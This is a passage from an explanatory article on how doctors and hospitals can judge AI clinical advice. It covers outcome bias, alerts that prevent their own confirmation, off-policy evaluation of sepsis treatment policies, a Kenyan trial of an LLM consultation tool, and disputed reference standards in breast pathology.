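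Clinicians can also learn from structured reviews of past cases. AHRQ's *Calibrate Dx* (2022) guides them through reviewing cases they choose and then discussing them with a trusted colleague. In a study by Grubenhoff and colleagues, summarised in Almanac's *Pediatric Emergency Department Provider Experience Using the Revised Safer Dx for Self-directed* (2026), paediatric emergency clinicians used a structured tool to judge their own diagnoses. The study covered 187 cases already considered at risk of error. The clinicians agreed moderately with expert reviewers, and those who found an error in their own case were much more likely to say they had changed their approach. None of this feedback separates the doctor's error from the AI system's unless the record also shows what the system advised and what the doctor thought before seeing the advice.

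### Judging a decision by its result

When doctors do learn an outcome, they may judge the decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker could have known, a tendency called outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 members of the public a case in which a man with chest pain had bypass surgery. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but it killed 8% of patients. When the doctor had made the decision and the operation succeeded, people rated the decision 1.81 on a scale from −3 to 3. When the operation failed, they rated the same decision 0.45. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed the bias.

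Doctors do this too. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to rate the care in written cases. They randomised which ending each physician saw. The figures are the shares who considered the care adequate:

| Case, and quality of care as written | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
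| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A bad outcome halved the share who approved of good care, and a good outcome tripled the share who approved of poor care. The outcome made no significant difference in a fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, so judgments of very good decisions may be less affected by the outcome.

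In a similar experiment, reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors who had made a definite mistake by failing to consider a second plausible diagnosis. In one case, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia without considering a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. On a ten-point scale where 6 is a pass, the average mark for the same oversight was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the missed diagnosis caused harm.

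It is sometimes right to learn from a bad outcome. If a doctor is unsure how well a drug works, a patient's stroke should lower the doctor's estimate of its effectiveness, as the likelihood ratio of 0.4 shows. But the people in the bypass experiment already knew the death rate, so one death gave them no reason to think the decision was worse.

One bad outcome can also change how a doctor treats other patients. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) studied 530 doctors in Ontario who each had a patient with a major bleed on warfarin. Afterwards, these doctors' odds of prescribing warfarin to other patients with atrial fibrillation were 21% lower. For a doctor who had prescribed it to half of such patients, that would be a fall to about 44%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.62 to 1.00,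 so it only just included no change. Prescriptions of an unrelated heart drug did not change significantly, so a general shift in prescribing is a less likely explanation.

Doctors did not significantly change their prescribing after a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke. They seem to see a bleed on the drug as something they caused, and a stroke without it as the course of the disease. If they judged AI advice the same way, then after a bleed they would learn to distrust recommendations to anticoagulate, but after a stroke they wouldn't learn to distrust recommendations not to.

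Obstetricians may react similarly. In *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* (The Conversation), the health economist Manasvini Singh describes her analysis of 86,000 deliveries at two hospitals. After complications in one delivery, doctors were more likely to switch methods for their next patient, from vaginal to caesarean or the reverse.

Hospitals can reduce outcome bias by hiding the patient's outcome from reviewers until they have judged the decision. Plaum and colleagues also suggest reviewing cases whatever their outcome, because reviews prompted only by harm miss poor decisions that happened to end well.

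### Suggestions that a test can settle within hours

Individual patients are far more informative when a test can settle the question quickly. Suppose a trainee is treating a breathless patient for pneumonia, and an AI system suggests that the patient has a pulmonary embolism. A CT scan can show the clot the same day, before treatment has much chance to alter the evidence. Assume the scan is positive in 90% of patients with an embolism and 5% of those without one. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which would raise a probability of 50% to 95%, while a negative result would lower it to about 10%. It would take 93 stroke-free years to reach the same likelihood ratio for whether apixaban works.

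When results come quickly, a doctor can also combine them across patients. A doctor who scanned 30 patients on the AI system's suggestion and found 12 embolisms could estimate within weeks or months that roughly 40% of its suggestions were right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. One doctor's patients could not provide a similarly useful estimate for the apixaban advice. The embolism estimate covers only patients for whom the system suggested an embolism, so the doctor would need to follow up a random sample of other breathless patients to learn how many embolisms it missed.

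Feedback that arrives quickly can still be unclear. Butler and colleagues checked emergency diagnoses of pneumonia in patients admitted to hospital against later chest images and discharge diagnoses. A chest image supported 65% of the emergency diagnoses, but only 26% of the patients still had a diagnosis of pneumonia at discharge. At least 39% of the patients therefore had a supporting image but no discharge diagnosis of pneumonia. Shadows on a chest image can have other causes, such as fluid from heart failure, and a discharge diagnosis is only the opinion of the hospital's doctors. A clinician who received the image result would usually conclude that the emergency diagnosis was right, while one who received only the discharge summary would usually conclude that it was wrong.

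## Outcomes changed by the recommendation, and what trials can settle

One patient's outcome depends heavily on chance, but a hospital can average out chance by following hundreds of patients. However, when doctors act on a recommendation, they change the outcomes that would otherwise show whether it was right, and following more patients doesn't solve that problem.

### An alert that prevents its own confirmation

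Suppose an AI system flags 100 hospital patients, each with a 40% risk of a serious event if nobody treats them. Doctors give 80 of them a treatment that halves the risk:

| | Patients | Risk | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Not treated | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| All flagged | 100 | 24% | 24 |

The alert correctly forecast that 40% of the flagged patients would have an event without treatment. Treatment prevented 16 events, so an auditor who only counted events among flagged patients would conclude that the alert is right 24% of the time. If doctors had treated all 100 patients, there would have been 20 events and the alert would have looked even worse.

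The mistake can carry over to the next version of the system. If the developer retrains it on these outcomes, it will learn that such patients have a 24% risk. A doctor who treats only patients with a risk above 30% would then leave these patients untreated, and their risk would return to 40%.

A forecast that stays accurate after doctors start using it may be useless. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* for a simple case, in which a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now treats according to the model. If the predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after the change, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

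Poor accuracy after deployment is also ambiguous. As van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, it can come from a poor model or from a useful one whose alerts led to treatment that prevented the predicted outcome. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent validation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which detected 33% of sepsis cases and was correct in 12% of its alerts. Successful treatment is unlikely to explain all of this poor performance. If the model's true sensitivity were 60%, doctors would have had to prevent sepsis in about two-thirds of the patients it correctly flagged for the measured sensitivity to fall to 33%.

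### Forecasts that bring about the outcome

A forecast can also appear right because doctors acted on it. Suppose an AI system predicts that 90 of 100 patients who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest will die, when only 60 would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 80 patients, who all die, and 12 of the other 20 die despite full treatment. The total is 92 deaths, so the forecast looks almost perfect. But 32 of the 80 would have lived with full treatment, and the records can't show which ones.

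Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, so they no longer receive it. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats patients who gain little and excludes those who would benefit.

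Suppose that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 30% without it. The new policy widens the gap in survival between the two groups, so the model becomes better at telling survivors from the rest. The table compares this with the alert, assuming that another 100 patients had a risk of 10% and no flag, and that nobody received the treatment before. As in the electrocardiogram study, the score measures how well the model ranks patients, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ties count as half.

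| | Score before | Score after | Effect on patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert that leads to treatment | 0.70 | 0.62 | 16 fewer events |
| Survival forecast that leads to withheld radiotherapy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20 more deaths per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours |

A hospital that monitored only the score would probably withdraw the helpful alert and keep the harmful forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that such forecasts can arise with ordinary treatment effects, and that the score can rise by more than 0.1. Their proofs cover only one binary patient characteristic and a fixed earlier policy, so they don't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

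### Confounding by severity

A hospital might try to avoid these problems by comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors did not. The two groups usually differ in how ill they were, because doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively. In this invented example, the treatment lowers mortality for everyone:

| | Treated | Untreated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severely ill | 320 of 800 died (40%) | 100 of 200 died (50%) |
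| Mildly ill | 10 of 200 died (5%) | 80 of 800 died (10%) |
| All patients | 330 of 1,000 died (33%) | 180 of 1,000 died (18%) |

In the bottom row, treatment seems to nearly double the death rate because most treated patients were severely ill. Comparing patients of equal severity removes this error, but only because the records include how ill each patient was. A doctor's impression that someone "looks bad" also influences treatment, but often nobody records it.

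The same doubt applies to one of the field's best-known results, from a sepsis alert called TREWS. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this rare prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes. However, clinicians decided which alerts to act on. The comparison understates the benefit of a quick response if they responded fastest to the sickest patients, but overstates it if they tended to leave alerts unanswered for patients with little chance of recovery.

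### Scoring a treatment policy from old records

Some AI systems recommend a sequence of treatments. Developers often build them with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best final result. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state a patient may be in. Trying an untested policy on patients could be dangerous, so researchers first use the records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment to estimate how well the policy would have worked. This is called off-policy evaluation.

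The usual method gives each patient's history a weight:

weight = (p₁ ÷ q₁) × (p₂ ÷ q₂) × … × (pₙ ÷ qₙ)

At each step, p is the probability that the AI would choose the action the patient received, and q is the probability that clinicians would choose it. If clinicians chose an action 30% of the time and the AI would choose it 60% of the time, that step doubles the patient's weight. The weighted average of the patients' outcomes estimates how patients would do under the AI's policy.

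Many systems always pick one action in a given state, so p is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. A patient's weight then falls to zero if the clinician departs from the AI's choice even once. If clinicians choose the AI's action 30% of the time at each of five steps, only 0.3⁵, or 0.243%, of patient histories match throughout. Out of 10,000 patients, about 24 would contribute to the estimate. If four of those 24 died, the estimated mortality would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 37%.

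Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found the same problem in real data. They used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis and divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Of the 3,855 patients set aside for testing, an average of only 25 had a history that matched the learned policy. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

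With so few patients, the scores could not reliably separate good policies from bad ones. One scoring method favoured the learned policy, while another ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. The second result again reflects confounding by severity. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors have histories that match "never treat", and doctors withheld these treatments mainly from less ill patients.

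Gottesman and colleagues also showed that a simpler argument for a policy, that patients do best when their doses happen to match it, is unreliable. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the learned policy's, but the curves had the same shape for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that gave no treatment.

Another weakness of the weights is that researchers have to estimate the clinicians' true probabilities from the same records. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* adds that a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so those who died would have almost no weight.

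Researchers can make the estimates more stable by limiting which decisions the system advises on. The system in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* gives advice only when similar patients have received several different treatments, so there is evidence about more than one option. Its scores drew on the equivalent of 705 to 785 patients out of 1,000, compared with a few hundred or fewer in other recent attempts on the same data. This approach doesn't remove confounding from factors missing from the records.

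### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They trained it on data from 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis in Boston hospitals, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each four-hour period, the software assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested doses of fluid and vasopressor.

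The AI Clinician had only scored old records, so the prescribers in those records never saw its suggestions. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* nevertheless reports that mortality was significantly lower when prescribers "followed" them. In fact, their doses matched what the system would have recommended. Gottesman's team had found a similar association between low mortality and doses that matched a random policy. Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Faisal were also on that team, so they knew about this problem.

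Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in early 2019, partly because a policy of giving no drugs outscored the clinicians' treatment in most of their tests. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the method scores "no drugs" only on the healthiest patients, but denied that this bias explained their own result. They argued that a system misled by healthy untreated patients would have recommended nothing, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter's team had built a different model and used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

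The reply addresses one bias, but a method that can score "no drugs" above ordinary care can't show that another policy is better than ordinary care. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that other sepsis studies had found the same high score for "no drugs" using the same methods they used to justify their AI policies.

Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is reassuring about safety but less so about the evaluation, because if clinicians chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, only about three in ten million treatment histories would match the recommendations for five steps in a row. The researchers wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

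Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the system. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial registry entry, the developers then ran the system in "shadow mode", showing batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians. The next step was a planned bedside study with an estimated 64 participants, which Veeva's copy, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes as preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but AI Analytics' copy, also titled *AI Clinician XP2* and retrieved three years later, lists the study's status as unknown and the last update as February 2023.

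A later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined only when to add vasopressin, using data from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. According to a summary by Lesnick, the model would have recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose care matched the model's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The interval accounts for chance but not for unrecorded differences between patients. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

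*EHR-MPC* (2026) reports that a policy's scores from old records are still unstable when the policy differs from what clinicians did. It also tests its policy on simulated patients, which avoids that problem, but the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, advises treating most outputs of such algorithms as hypotheses.

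### Emulated trials, silent deployment and monitoring

Researchers can make better use of old records by emulating a trial. They describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatment strategies it would compare, when follow-up would begin and which outcomes would count. They then find patients in the records who would have qualified and adjust for recorded differences between the groups.

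Using the same start of follow-up for both groups prevents a common error. Suppose researchers want to compare restarting apixaban six weeks after a bleed with waiting until twelve weeks. If they compare patients who restarted at each date, the later group can't include anyone who died in week eight, so waiting looks safer than it is. An emulated trial starts follow-up at six weeks for both strategies, so it includes deaths in week eight. It still can't correct for an unrecorded reason to restart early, such as a doctor's judgement that the bleed was trivial.

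In a silent deployment, the AI system runs on current patients but the staff treating them don't see its output. Its advice can't change the outcomes, although ordinary treatment still does. Suppose doctors would have treated 30 of the 100 flagged patients without an alert. There would be 34 events in the silent period (6 among the treated and 28 among the untreated), compared with 24 once doctors see the alerts. So the alerts prevented about 10 events, and ordinary care would have prevented the other 6.

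The comparison is fair only if nothing else changed between the two periods. A silent test also doesn't show how people respond. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists what success on past data leaves out, including the burden of alerts, how clinicians adapt to them and errors in deploying the system.

After deployment, a hospital can account for the effects of treatment by using a model that gives two forecasts for each patient, one with treatment and one without. The hospital then compares each outcome with the forecast for the care the patient received. In the alert example, the model predicts 16 events among the 80 treated patients and 8 among the 20 untreated, matching the observed counts.

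A correct total doesn't prove that both forecasts are right. An untreated risk of 30% and a treatment that lowers it by only a quarter would also produce 24 events, 18 among the treated and 6 among the untreated. With so few patients, nobody could tell 18 and 6 from 16 and 8. The hospital therefore needs outside evidence about the treatment's effect, preferably from a randomised trial.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend monitoring changes in treatment and patient outcomes, and criticise American and European regulators' guidance for focusing on predictive performance. They consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. In such a trial, researchers give the system to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians. Every patient then counts, whether or not the clinician followed the advice, so it no longer matters who chose to follow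 it.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in 16 clinics of the private network Penda Health, in and around Nairobi. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Fifty-two officers used the clinics' electronic record with an LLM system called AI Consult, and 51 used the same record without it.

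AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. It automatically read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The officer could accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and analysed 9,347. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

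| | With AI Consult | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the system reduced treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

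The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that only advises. Under the standard formula, with the same allowance they made for grouping by officer, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would require about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as the trial analysed.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against AI Consult, while the adjusted ratio is clearly below 1. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware.

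If some clinics have higher failure rates than others, an imbalance like this can reverse a comparison. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

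The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. Randomising 103 officers, some much busier than others, did not balance the clinics between the groups. Randomising thousands of patients individually would probably have done so.

The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is the better estimate. It still depends on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures, or fewer than two per officer. The model's estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because this type of model pulls each clinic's result towards the average.

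There is some uncertainty in the result because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group, and excluded 254 more because of departures from the protocol. These numbers are large compared with the number of failures, which was about 100 in each group. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a large benefit or a large harm, but doesn't settle whether there was a small benefit.

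### Better notes and 1,000 red alerts

The process measures were more favourable. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated officers with AI Consult higher on diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74), treatment plan (1.71) and completeness of notes (1.68). All three differences were statistically significant.

However, the experts judged what officers had written, and AI Consult let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so a note could improve without any change in the patient's care. The groups did not differ significantly in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or the treatment of high blood pressure, which are closer measures of the treatment itself. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient. Running the LLM cost less, at 4 cents, but this figure excludes the system's other costs.

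An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the LLM's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel found their response clinically justified in only 284.

The advice here was usually good, but officers often failed to make full use of it, so automation bias is not the only danger. An officer who accepts only part of a recommendation may leave out the part that matters. Even if the panel objected to every full acceptance and every refusal, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses were partial adherence.

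The review covered only red alerts, so selective verification hides any serious errors that received a green signal.

### Rare events

Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes than the composite measure, but they were rare, affecting 14 of the analysed patients in the AI group (0.3%) and 17 in the other group (0.4%). Independent reviewers linked none of the serious events to AI Consult, but there were too few events to rule out rare harm.

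Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by Waton and Das suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. The standard formula gives a similar figure of about 109,000 patients to distinguish event rates of 0.4% and 0.3%, or 164,000 after allowing for the grouping of patients by officer. At the Kenyan trial's pace, enrolling 100,000 patients would take about two years and five months. The MASAI trial in Sweden reached that size, but within an established screening programme.

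### Two systematic reviews from October 2026

Two systematic reviews of AI decision support in primary care appeared in October 2026, but both stopped searching too early to include the Kenyan trial. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies published by the end of 2025. In one, AI analysis of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weak heartbeat (low ejection fraction) from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another, a dementia marker used alone did not increase diagnoses. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as symptoms or function. Neither showed a benefit, and one result in patients with muscle and joint pain favoured usual care.

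Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found 11 studies, only two of which had planned in advance to measure safety. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI output, overrode it or relied on it. Without those figures, a trial that finds no benefit can't show whether the advice was poor or clinicians ignored it. The Kenyan data on red alerts are valuable partly for this reason.

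Both reviews include randomised trials by Yao and colleagues and by Seol and colleagues, but they rate the trials differently. Jain and colleagues had "some concerns" about the risk of bias, while Naye and colleagues rated it high. The reviews still reach much the same conclusion, that AI systems sometimes improve how care is given but have not been shown to improve patients' health in primary care.

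### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

Process measures are attractive because trials can detect changes in them with far fewer patients than they need to detect changes in outcomes. If an AI system raised the share of patients on the correct apixaban dose from 80% to 90%, a trial could detect the change with about 200 patients in each group. Detecting the wrong dose's effect on stroke rates would take about 13,800 in each group, under the assumptions used earlier for the 82-year-old woman.

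Correct dosing is a reasonable substitute for measuring patients' outcomes because a randomised trial tested how the dosing rule affected them, and an auditor can check the dose from age, weight and creatinine without using the AI. A high rating for a clinical note is a weaker substitute because nobody has shown how much a better note reduces treatment failure, and the software can write part of the note.

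In meta-analyses cited by Naye and colleagues, older decision support systems produced small to moderate improvements in prescribing, testing and similar tasks, but their effects on patients were small and inconsistent. Physiological measurements can also be poor proxies for survival. Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 90-day survival because earlier trials had shown that treatments aimed at improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can lead to worse survival.

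Still, better care may have helped patients even when a trial finds no change in outcomes. Suppose AI Consult improved the treatment of one patient in ten, and better treatment halved those patients' 2% risk of failure. The overall rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%, and a trial would need about 600,000 patients to detect that, even before allowing for the grouping of patients by officer. For many recommendations, a well-chosen process measure is the only evidence researchers can realistically collect.

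The choice between measuring process and measuring outcomes should depend on how strongly other evidence links the two. A trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena tested whether an LLM's feedback improved compliance with a sepsis care standard among 66 emergency physicians. Any benefit to patients from better compliance depends on whether the standard itself is right.

### Evidence that expires

Even a large, well-run trial tests only the version of the system that clinicians used. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026, more than 11 months after the last patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such systems can do.

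A newer model isn't necessarily safer in the same clinic. It may make fewer errors but introduce new ones that officers haven't learned to recognise, or raise so many more alerts that officers stop reading them. The evidence from Kenya, which showed a reassuring safety record but no benefit, applies to the old version. Some of that evidence should still be useful for newer models, such as how often treatment fails in these clinics and how many patients a future trial would need.

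Keeping one version of the model throughout a trial would make the result easier to interpret, but patients might receive advice from an outdated model. Researchers could instead test the whole service, including a fixed procedure for approving updates, and keep randomising officers as versions change. Such a trial would show whether the service works on average, but it might include too few patients per version to reveal that one update had made things worse. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends responding to a substantial change in patients, workflow or clinical standards with a review, a return to an earlier version or a new prospective test.

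Researchers can check a model more quickly using stored cases. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, AI output, expert ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 consultations they reviewed. Other researchers could then run a new model on the same notes and ask experts to judge only the cases where its advice differs. The stored outcomes would help little with those cases, because the officers who treated the patients had seen either different advice or none.

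## Recommendations for which no agreed standard exists

Testing a new model on stored cases works only if experts can agree on the right advice for each case. For some recommendations they can't, and no guideline, trial or later outcome will settle the question. How much a doctor can still check depends on why there is no agreed answer.

### When the reference standard is an opinion

A biopsy is the usual reference standard for breast cancer, but a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 American pathologists to read 60 biopsies each, one slide per case. They compared the 6,900 readings with the consensus of three specialists, who had first read every slide independently.

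| Consensus diagnosis | Pathologists' readings that agreed | Specialists' own first readings that agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Atypia means abnormal-looking cells that raise a woman's risk of later cancer. In DCIS, the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. When the consensus diagnosis was atypia, 35% of the pathologists' readings were milder and 17% were more severe.

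Overall agreement was 75.3%. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes pathologists' annoyance that the study seemed to suggest nearly a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. The overall figure probably understates agreement in ordinary practice. Atypia and DCIS made up 60% of the test cases and invasive cancer only 10%, whereas nearly a quarter of American breast biopsies show invasive cancer. The 48% agreement on atypia doesn't depend on that mix.

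The three specialists all agreed on only 180 of the 240 cases before they met to discuss the rest. In 17 of the other 60, their final diagnosis differed from the participating pathologists' most common diagnosis, and no further test of the slides could show which group was right.

Developers use this kind of consensus to score AI systems. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, for example, used the consensus of three pathologists as the reference for 240 digital slides. If a program calls one of the atypia slides benign, that counts as an error, although many practising pathologists might have called it benign too.

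Pathologists disagree most about lesions in the middle of the range. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on high-grade DCIS but only moderate agreement on low-grade DCIS and one common form of atypia. The error rate also depends on how researchers choose the cases. The evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites Segnan and colleagues' analysis of 27 studies, in which pathologists misread benign lesions as DCIS in 0% to 3.2% of cases when researchers used consecutive, random or stratified samples, but in up to 34% when doctors had sent the cases for a second opinion. Doctors are likely to want an AI opinion on the same sort of case, and pathologists' diagnoses are least reliable there as a standard for checking the AI.

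### Cancers that might have stayed harmless

Suppose AI-supported screening finds 100 additional early cancers. Pathologists confirm them all, surgeons remove them, and all 100 women stay well. If 30 of the cancers would never have caused harm, the medical records don't show which 30, so all 100 cases look like successes for the AI system.

The diagnosis was correct every time, but nobody can check whether the cancer needed treatment, because the operation removed it before anyone could see what it would have done. If a woman declines surgery and stays well for 20 years, her cancer was harmless for those 20 years, but she could only find that out by taking the risk of leaving it untreated.

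Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by comparing randomised groups. Suppose that over 20 years doctors diagnose cancer in 400 of 10,000 women offered screening and 340 of 10,000 women not offered it. If the gap remains long after screening stops, about 60 of the 400 diagnoses were probably of harmless cancers, but nobody can tell which ones.

Trials can also test whether it is safe to delay treatment. The COMET trial, which Hwang and colleagues published in 2024, randomly assigned women with low-risk DCIS to surgery or active monitoring. After two years, 5.9% of the surgery group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had an invasive cancer in the same breast. Two years is short for a disease that can take much longer to progress. The result is also again an average, so it would help a doctor judge an AI system's advice to monitor women like these, but it would not show whether a particular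 woman's DCIS was safe to leave.

### Too few similar patients

A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 700 patients in a country of 70 million. Even if all of them joined a trial, there would be fewer than the 1,170 patients needed to tell a yearly stroke risk of 5% from one of 2%.

Agreed standards are also scarce for patients who have several illnesses, because there are so many possible combinations. A list of 20 common chronic conditions gives 1,140 combinations of three and 15,504 of five. Committees can't write a guideline for each, and a patient's combination may never have been studied in a trial. An AI system can still produce a fluent recommendation for it. The doctor can check parts of that recommendation, such as whether two of the drugs interact, but each part may be acceptable while the whole plan is too much for the patient.

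A doctor can occasionally run a trial on one patient, switching between a drug and a placebo in random order while the patient records symptoms. This suits a stable condition with symptoms that respond quickly to treatment, such as chronic pain. It can't test a drug that prevents a rare event, or an irreversible operation.

### Patterns that no clinician can see

Some AI systems use features of an image or a heart tracing that clinicians can't recognise. Clinicians can't check these systems' results by rereading the same image or tracing, but they may be able to use another test. For example, one electrocardiogram program increased diagnoses of a weak heartbeat in primary care, and clinicians can check its results with an ultrasound scan, which shows how well the heart pumps.

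A forecast with no such test is harder to verify. Suppose a system examines a photograph of the retina, predicts dementia within 15 years and recommends a preventive drug. No eye specialist can see the pattern the system uses, the outcome may take 15 years to appear, and the drug may change it. Developers could test the forecast on old photographs of people whose later health they know. This would check the forecast for a group, but it would not test the recommendation to take the drug.

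### When to restart apixaban

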